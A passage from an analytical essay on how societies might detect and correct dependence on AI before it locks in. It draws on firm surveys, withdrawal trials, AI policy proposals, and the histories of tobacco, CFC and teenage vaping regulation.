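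Most firms have not gone far on either count. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Census data in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* show that 57% of American firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. When the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment in the past six months, 2.0% reported a decrease, 2.3% an increase and the rest no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

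A firm that has kept all its staff can probably still work without AI. But total employment can hide the change that matters, since a software company that stopped hiring beginners and took on salespeople instead would report no change. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey also expect a larger effect over the next three years, predicting that AI will cut employment at their firms by 0.7%, and a third of the organisations covered in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) expect it to reduce their workforce within a year.

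The best evidence against lock-in today is that many people still do the same work without AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. The share reaches half in only 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of individual job tasks. So for nearly every task, most of the people who do it work without AI. An employer that had to give up AI could usually learn how to manage from employees who already do the task without it.

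The detailed evidence on governments comes from single cases, such as the Pentagon, rather than from surveys. It is unknown how typical these cases are of public offices, which is a problem because the argument is about places like the housing office.

### Why wide adoption may not bring lock-in quickly

The number of smokers was a fair guide to the number of people dependent on cigarettes, but AI can be widely used and still be easy to give up. Workers' own estimates imply that generative AI saved 2.2% of all working hours in early 2026, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, according to FRED's statistical series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. If everyone lost AI tomorrow and could still do their work the old way, employers would need roughly that much extra time, which would be a nuisance but hardly lock-in.

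The saving is up from 1.6% a year earlier. Nobody knows whether a 10% saving would be enough to lock employers in, but as an illustration, the saving would reach 10% around 2040 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, and around 2031 if it kept rising by the same proportion. Both projections fit the data perfectly but differ by nine years, so one year of data is little help in estimating L.

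Averages also hide the functions where lock-in could come early. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used AI around the start of 2026, compared with 18% of all firms. If programming were locked in by 2032, the national average might barely show it.

### When a better product solves the problem

A harm can end without a correction cycle if a company fixes its product. Bastani and colleagues' AI tutor largely prevented the loss of learning, and a company could make a similar tutor the default for every pupil's account overnight. For schoolwork, C could therefore arrive much sooner than any of the dates above.

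This works best when the buyer wants the harm to end. A school pays for learning and might well choose an AI that refuses to write essays, but a pupil with an essay due in the morning will open a different app. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no apparent economic incentive for companies to encourage people to use their products less, which curing attachment would often require. Products that look better can also prolong the harm, as filters and low-tar brands did by helping worried smokers to keep smoking.

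Better AI would probably make institutional reliance worse. The fewer mistakes the housing office's system makes, the weaker the case for paying clerks who can work without it. Tenants would usually get better answers, but the office would be less able to cope if the system failed.

### New models and old evidence

Each new model means that researchers must gather part of the evidence again. Suppose a trial takes two years to plan, run and publish, and companies release a new model every six months. By the time the results come out, users have moved on by four models, and the company can answer that it has fixed the problem or withdrawn the product. Repeating the trial with the latest model leaves the same gap two years later. People keep using AI in the meantime, so correction (C) is delayed but lock-in (L) is not.

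Findings about the practice people miss when they rely on AI mostly still hold when the model changes. But researchers have to measure again, for each new model, how often a chatbot confirms a delusion or how attached people become to it. Regulators need such findings to decide what a company must change, so the replacement of models threatens their conclusions about companionship more than those about learning.

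Kapoor and colleagues plan to deal with the problem in their own field by regularly repeating their tests of AI research ability as models improve. That is manageable for tests of software, but a study of schoolchildren has to wait for the children to go through school.

Turnover helps correction in one way, because a company can retire a harmful model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT within two years of launching it, and no regulator could have taken a cigarette brand away from its smokers so completely.

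The surveys that might reveal lock-in also keep restarting, because their questions change. In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI in producing goods or services to AI in any business function, and measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order, and now asks firms about "Super Intelligence or SI". Anyone trying to date lock-in from this survey has less than a year of figures that are certain to be comparable.

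## What could shorten the cycle

Governments could probably save the most time by measuring dependence now and agreeing in advance which findings would trigger new rules. They cannot speed up the training of experts or outcomes that take five years to appear, so they would also have to delay lock-in. The easiest way to do that is probably to have people regularly work without AI. Hardly anyone has tried these measures on AI, so most of the evidence comes from other fields, including the unusually fast corrections of ozone damage and of vaping among American teenagers.

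### Getting evidence sooner

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that controlled studies of chatbot users typically last only weeks. But some people have relied on ChatGPT for four years, so a researcher with the right records could study four-year effects today. Companies hold most of those records.

Researchers cannot rely on companies to share data voluntarily. In 2023 Twitter ended free access for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month, as Belli recounts. European law now gives researchers a firmer claim to data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission put ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, making it the first AI chatbot to come under these rules (Hajdari 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

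From January 2027, researchers vetted by regulators will be able to request OpenAI's data to study risks to society, including risks to minors and mental well-being. However, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. The designation clearly covers the 159.1 million Europeans who search the web with ChatGPT, but it may not cover a student who has ChatGPT write an essay. The Digital Services Act's list of risks also does not mention loss of skill.

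Users can also donate their records. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European privacy law to obtain their conversation histories and gave them to researchers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and other academics can apply to see part of them. Researchers don't need a company's permission to use donated histories, but people willing to show strangers everything they have typed are probably unusual. The histories also show only what people delegated to AI, not what they can still do without it.

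Researchers can find out more directly what AI does to its users by taking it away from some of them at random. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They asked 306 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to give them up for one day, and blocked 36 AI services in the participants' browsers. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw other people more often. They were still less lonely two weeks after they could use AI again. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI.

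This is better evidence of social harm than the earlier four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which people chose how long to talk to the chatbot. But the effect is small, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out compared with 14% of the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group stood to earn much more. The participants also knew what they had given up, which could have affected their answers. The two groups spent about the same time working, but the trial did not measure their output or skills.

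The trial was also quick. The first participants started in May 2026 and the paper appeared in November. Zhao and colleagues add that as non-users disappear, it will become harder to run trials that introduce people to AI, but not ones that withdraw it.

But withdrawal trials can miss the most dependent people. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten South Korean workers and students to go without language models for four working days. One student said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Another participant put tasks off until the study was over.

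Both studies also took AI away from individuals while their friends and colleagues kept using it, so they could not detect harm to whole institutions. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* points out that most social media trials have the same limitation.

### Whether AI can speed up the research

AI can shorten the preparation and analysis of a study, but not the wait for its outcome. Suppose a trial with a five-year outcome normally takes a year to prepare and a year to analyse. If AI cut each of those two years to a month, the study would still take five years and two months instead of seven years, about a quarter less time.

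Researchers can avoid the wait by having language models play the users. Mitchell and colleagues see some value in this because nobody gets hurt and a simulated year takes little time. But they warn that the conversations become unrealistic over long periods and cannot reveal risks that are absent from the model's training data. The method seems almost useless for studying lost skill, because a simulated clerk does not forget how to write letters.

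Another approach is to look for early signs that predict the outcome, as doctors use blood pressure to predict strokes. A quiz on the day someone uses AI might predict that person's skill in five years. But early signs can be misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death, until a large trial found that some of these drugs made patients more likely to die. Researchers need at least one long study to learn which early signs to trust.

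*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) says it is unreasonable to expect large long-term studies so early in research on a new technology. That is fair, but funders could start such studies now. Doll and Hill began following British doctors in 1951 and had useful results by 1954 because they had enrolled so many.

A cohort study of AI needs a measure of people's skills from before they relied on it, and a good one already exists. In 2022 and 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested about 160,000 adults in reading, mathematics and problem-solving. Retesting some of them in 2028 would show whether heavy AI users had lost more skill than light users, though the two groups would differ in other ways too. The longer governments wait, the fewer people will have a test score from before they used AI.

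### Deciding before the proof is complete

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong proof before regulating repeats a tactic of the tobacco industry. They quote a doctor who urged the US Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence, and similar statements from a 1990 paper on climate change and a 2024 letter opposing an AI bill. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company cast doubt on the risks of smoking and later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

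The resemblance shows only that a call for evidence can be an excuse. The doctor was wrong in 1965 because the evidence on smoking was already strong. The evidence on AI dependence is much weaker, and many people who ask for more have no financial stake in AI.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what companies may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require labels at once, because they produce information and cost little.

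Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules for AI. These would require developers to register advanced models with the government, let outsiders assess the risks and report serious incidents. The most useful rule for addressing dependence would require developers to monitor how people use their systems after release and what effects this has. When Casper and colleagues compared seven governments in February 2025, only the EU had such a rule.

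They direct some of their criticism at a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for a high standard of evidence for policies that commit governments heavily. They call its recommendations too vague to carry out and object that it did not list five authors' industry ties. A larger group led by Bommasani has since declared such ties and made more specific proposals. It wants companies to disclose more about their safety practices, governments to monitor AI's effects after release, and the law to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. The two sides now largely agree on rules that produce evidence, but still differ on how much evidence should come before a restriction.

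*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) proposes testing remedies while the first evidence of harm is still coming in, according to the University of Cambridge's account of the paper. At present, scientists usually have to show that a product causes harm before anyone tests a remedy. If it took five years to establish a harm and four to find a remedy that works, overlapping the two could save up to four years.

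Orben and Matias also suggest that panels of experts or affected people decide how much evidence is enough to start testing remedies. The panels would require less evidence if a company obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests. Companies can now gain time by withholding data, but under this rule doing so would let testing start sooner. The proposal is untested, and companies would no doubt argue about what counts as obstruction.

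Governments can save more time by writing their response before the evidence arrives. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes "if-then commitments" for dangerous AI abilities, under which a company whose model can do X must already have protection Y in place. According to the article, a law that takes another 24 months after the danger appears may come too late.

Nobody seems to have written a trigger of this kind for dependence, but a city could, for example, make its housing office work without AI for one week a year. If the office answered fewer than half as many letters as usual, it would have to train more clerks before delegating more work to AI. The city could adopt this rule without first settling whether AI is harmful. However, the one-half threshold would be a guess, and managers could cheat by calling in extra staff for the week. The threshold in Park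 and colleagues' model would make a poor trigger because it is untested and, by their own measure, AI passed it years ago.

An expiry date limits the damage if a rule turns out to be wrong, but expiry dates have a mixed record. Most of the surveillance powers that the US Congress made temporary in 2001 became permanent in 2006. The American ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004, largely because its supporters no longer had the votes. The expiry date did not ensure that lawmakers decided on the evidence in either case. A rule about AI should last longer than the study meant to evaluate it, because a three-year rule would expire two years before anyone had five-year results.

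Requiring sellers to prove that a product is safe would save the most time. American law has done this for new tobacco products since 2009. By the end of 2024 regulators had authorised only a few dozen e-cigarettes, but shops still sold many unauthorised ones. Requiring proof of long-term safety for AI would amount to a ban, because companies replace their models long before a five-year study could finish. A milder rule would let companies sell a model if they paid for independent studies of its users and gave the researchers data.

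### What companies must reveal

Whistleblowers can save years when a company already knows about a harm. States sued Meta two years after Frances Haugen released its internal research. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects large AI developers' employees who report catastrophic dangers, and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such incident reports within 72 hours.

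Both laws are about disasters and do not cover dependence. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A million people slowly losing the ability to write would not meet that definition. An employee who revealed that a company was hiding research on skill loss might have no protection under SB 53, because hiding such research may not be illegal. Belli adds that SB 53 depends mainly on companies' own assessments, which use methods the companies choose.

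From July 2027, California's law on companion chatbots will require companies to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. This comes slightly closer to tracking dependence, although the figure measures emergencies instead.

A law could require companies to report on dependence every year, using a fixed definition, so that outsiders could see a trend. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but the company chose the definition itself and decided whether to publish the figure.

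Orben and Matias also want registries where the public can report harm from technology. Such registries can work quickly. The United States began using a new vaccine against rotavirus, a stomach infection, in 1998. By July 1999 a national registry had received 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies, and officials suspended the vaccine. But parents notice a bowel obstruction within hours, while people who lose a skill gradually have no single event to report. A registry would therefore be more useful for detecting attachment and delusions than lost skill.

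None of these duties would reveal much about institutional reliance. An AI company may know that a housing office uses its model, but not that the office has stopped hiring clerks. Casper and colleagues' rules apply almost entirely to developers, so governments would need separate rules for organisations that delegate work to AI. A public body could publish each year how many of its staff can still do a delegated task and when they last did it.

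### Buying time with practice

Lock-in depends on losing people who can do the work, so keeping them in practice delays it. Aviation has the most experience with this. American airline pilots must make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days, and since 2019 airlines have also had to train them to fly by hand in several difficult situations.

The evidence that regular practice preserves skill is encouraging but incomplete. In research by Haslbeck and Hoermann that Park and colleagues cite, airline pilots who had practised less recently flew less precisely by hand in a simulator. Nobody had assigned the pilots to practise more or less, so other differences between them may have contributed. Because automation seems to erode pilots' awareness more than their hand-flying, practice also has to include the thinking that the machine usually does, which a clerk would not get from only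 retyping AI drafts.

Someone also needs to check that a rule works. In 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the Federal Aviation Administration could not properly assess whether airline pilots were keeping up their manual skills. Few fields have spent as much on training as aviation, so without regular tests a housing office would probably be even less able to tell whether its staff were keeping up theirs.

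An institution can recover a lost skill much more easily if another has kept teaching it. The US Navy had stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars because satellite navigation was so much easier. In 2015 the Naval Academy brought the lessons back, partly out of fear that an enemy could disable the satellites. The Navy got help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject. If every school had dropped it, the Navy would have had to start from old textbooks and retired officers.

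In May 2024 a cyberattack forced Ascension, an American chain of about 140 hospitals, to work on paper for several weeks. A written fallback plan let the hospitals keep treating patients, but it had not kept staff in practice, and they described delays and mistakes with medicines.

Practicing without AI takes little extra time while AI saves little. At the current average saving of about 53 minutes a week, a worker who went without AI one day a week would lose about 11 minutes. A programmer who saves ten hours a week would lose two hours. The loss will grow as AI improves, which is a good reason to start practicing before people depend on it.

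It is unclear how much practice is enough. In Park and colleagues' simulation, occasional AI failures help in the same way as compulsory practice. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, people ended up with 2.7 times as much capability as when it never failed, though they still lost most of it. Park and colleagues suggest that organisations switch off their AI on purpose, as in a fire drill. Their model cannot be used to work out how often, because nobody has measured how fast office skills fade or return.

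An organisation can also delegate to AI more slowly. If a tenth of the housing office's clerks leave each year and it replaces half of them, 60% of the posts will still be filled after ten years, compared with 35% if it replaces none. The new clerks would need to answer real letters to learn the work. The city would be paying for labour it does not need on an ordinary day, as it does with firefighters, and it might reasonably do this for housing benefit but not for parking permits.

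Regulators will be more willing to order a harmful product off the market if its customers can switch to another supplier the same week, though making it easy to switch does little to preserve skills.

### Two fast corrections

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production. Getting from warning to treaty took 13 years, while tobacco took 48 years to get from evidence to settlement. That is nearly four times as fast, but AI would need to move nearly five times as fast as tobacco to reach a settlement by 2035.

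Governments signed the treaty before the proof was complete. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but most researchers accepted only later that CFCs had caused it. The treaty's first version required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. It also required regular scientific reviews, and governments tightened the limits as the evidence grew. Rich countries had almost stopped producing CFCs by 1996, 22 years after the warning.

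DuPont made an early if-then commitment on ozone. In 1975 the company, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. It did not say what evidence would count. When three senators reminded DuPont of its promise in early 1988, it refused to stop, then reversed that decision within weeks, after a new scientific report. The promise gave the senators something to hold DuPont to, but a more precise one might have led it to stop years earlier.

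Substitutes were probably the main reason CFCs were phased out so quickly, because they let people keep using deodorant and refrigerating food. Manufacturers could fill spray cans with other gases or use pumps, and few customers noticed. Chemical companies developed replacements for the CFCs in refrigerators and expected to make money from them.

Vaping among American teenagers fell even faster. The share of high school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month dropped from 27.5% in 2019 to 19.6% in early 2020 and 7.8% in 2024. The survey's methods changed during the pandemic, so the later figures are not strictly comparable, but the first drop came before schools closed.

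Several things happened at about the same time, and no study can cleanly separate their effects. Juul, the leading company, stopped selling most of its flavours, Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, and regulators acted against flavoured cartridges. An outbreak of lung injuries in 2019 also frightened people. Most of those injuries came from illegal cannabis products, so some teenagers may have quit nicotine because of a danger it did not pose.

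Some teenagers changed products instead of quitting. The action on cartridges did not cover disposable e-cigarettes, and the share of high school vapers who mainly used them rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020. Part of the later fall in student vaping came from new students who never started. Students who were 16 in 2019 were 21 in 2024, when 14.8% of Americans aged 18 to 24 still used e-cigarettes.

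| What helped | CFCs | Teenage vaping | AI dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | At first | Few makers of leading models, but anyone can run downloadable ones |
| Ready substitute | Yes, for sprays | Not needed | Trained people, who may take years to replace |
| Agency with powers | Yes | Yes | Only for some uses |
| Regular measurement | Yes | Yearly school survey | Of use, but not of dependence |

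Teenagers' attachment to chatbots is the kind of AI dependence most like vaping, because a few companies supply most of the products, teenagers have not used them for long, and adults broadly agree that something should be done. A school survey that asked the same questions about chatbots each year would fill the largest gap in the data. Within a year or two, it would show whether teenagers who lose access to one chatbot move to another, the way many vapers switched to disposable e-cigarettes.

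Institutional reliance on AI is not much like either case. Few companies make leading models, but millions of employers decide whether to delegate work to them. The substitute for AI is a trained person, who costs more and works more slowly, so customers would notice the change at once. The treaty on CFCs worked by replacing an ingredient without changing anyone's habits, but no such replacement exists for AI in most delegated work. The closest thing to one is an AI tutor that makes pupils do the thinking, which is another reason to expect schools to be corrected first.

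### The case against acting early

Ambrose (2026) argues against hasty rules in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include technology companies. In Ambrose's view, every new technology sets off a rush to protect children, and legislators are now copying measures that already failed for social media. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors, legal time limits and talk of "addiction", and fears that nearly 100 state bills will become a patchwork that is expensive to obey and protects nobody.

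Much of Ambrose's argument is reasonable. China's early limits on gaming give some reason to doubt time limits, and children can learn from a good AI tutor. But Ambrose accepts that recent suicides show a clear need for effective rules, and recommends that governments fund more research, require companies to disclose paid content and set standards for conversations about suicide. These recommendations are mostly compatible with the process rules Casper and colleagues want. However, Ambrose relies heavily on parental controls, which cannot help adults or institutions.

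Early rules can also remain in force after the reasons for them have gone. The European Community banned snus, a tobacco that people place under the lip, in 1992. Sweden got an exemption when it joined the EU, and Swedish men now have some of the lowest rates of smoking and lung cancer in Europe. Snus may not fully explain those rates, but it is much less dangerous than cigarettes, and the ban, which is still in force, has probably kept some smokers elsewhere from switching. A ban on AI companions could do similar harm if the companions turned out to help lonely people more than they hurt them.

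Rules against vaping raised the same worry, that teenagers would go back to cigarettes. Nationally, the share of high school students who smoked instead fell from 5.8% in 2019 to 1.7% in 2024. So restrictions do not always backfire, but regulators knew this only because they measured both vaping and smoking every year.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their rules. Companies say that paperwork is a burden, but the largest developers have already promised to do much of it. Others fear that disclosure will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is the purpose of evidence. The reply is less convincing where politicians are already panicking, since they could draw a false conclusion from a frightening figure with no comparison. OpenAI's 0.15%, for example, means little without knowing how many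 people were as attached to a television character or a radio host.

A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on (part of Collingridge's dilemma), so the safest early rules are those a government can easily drop. For example, a city could require its own housing office to practise working without AI. It could end the experiment in the next budget, and would not need to ban anything or collect private conversations. Tenants would wait longer for some answers, and if the clerks turned out not to need the practice, the city would have wasted a few days of work a year.
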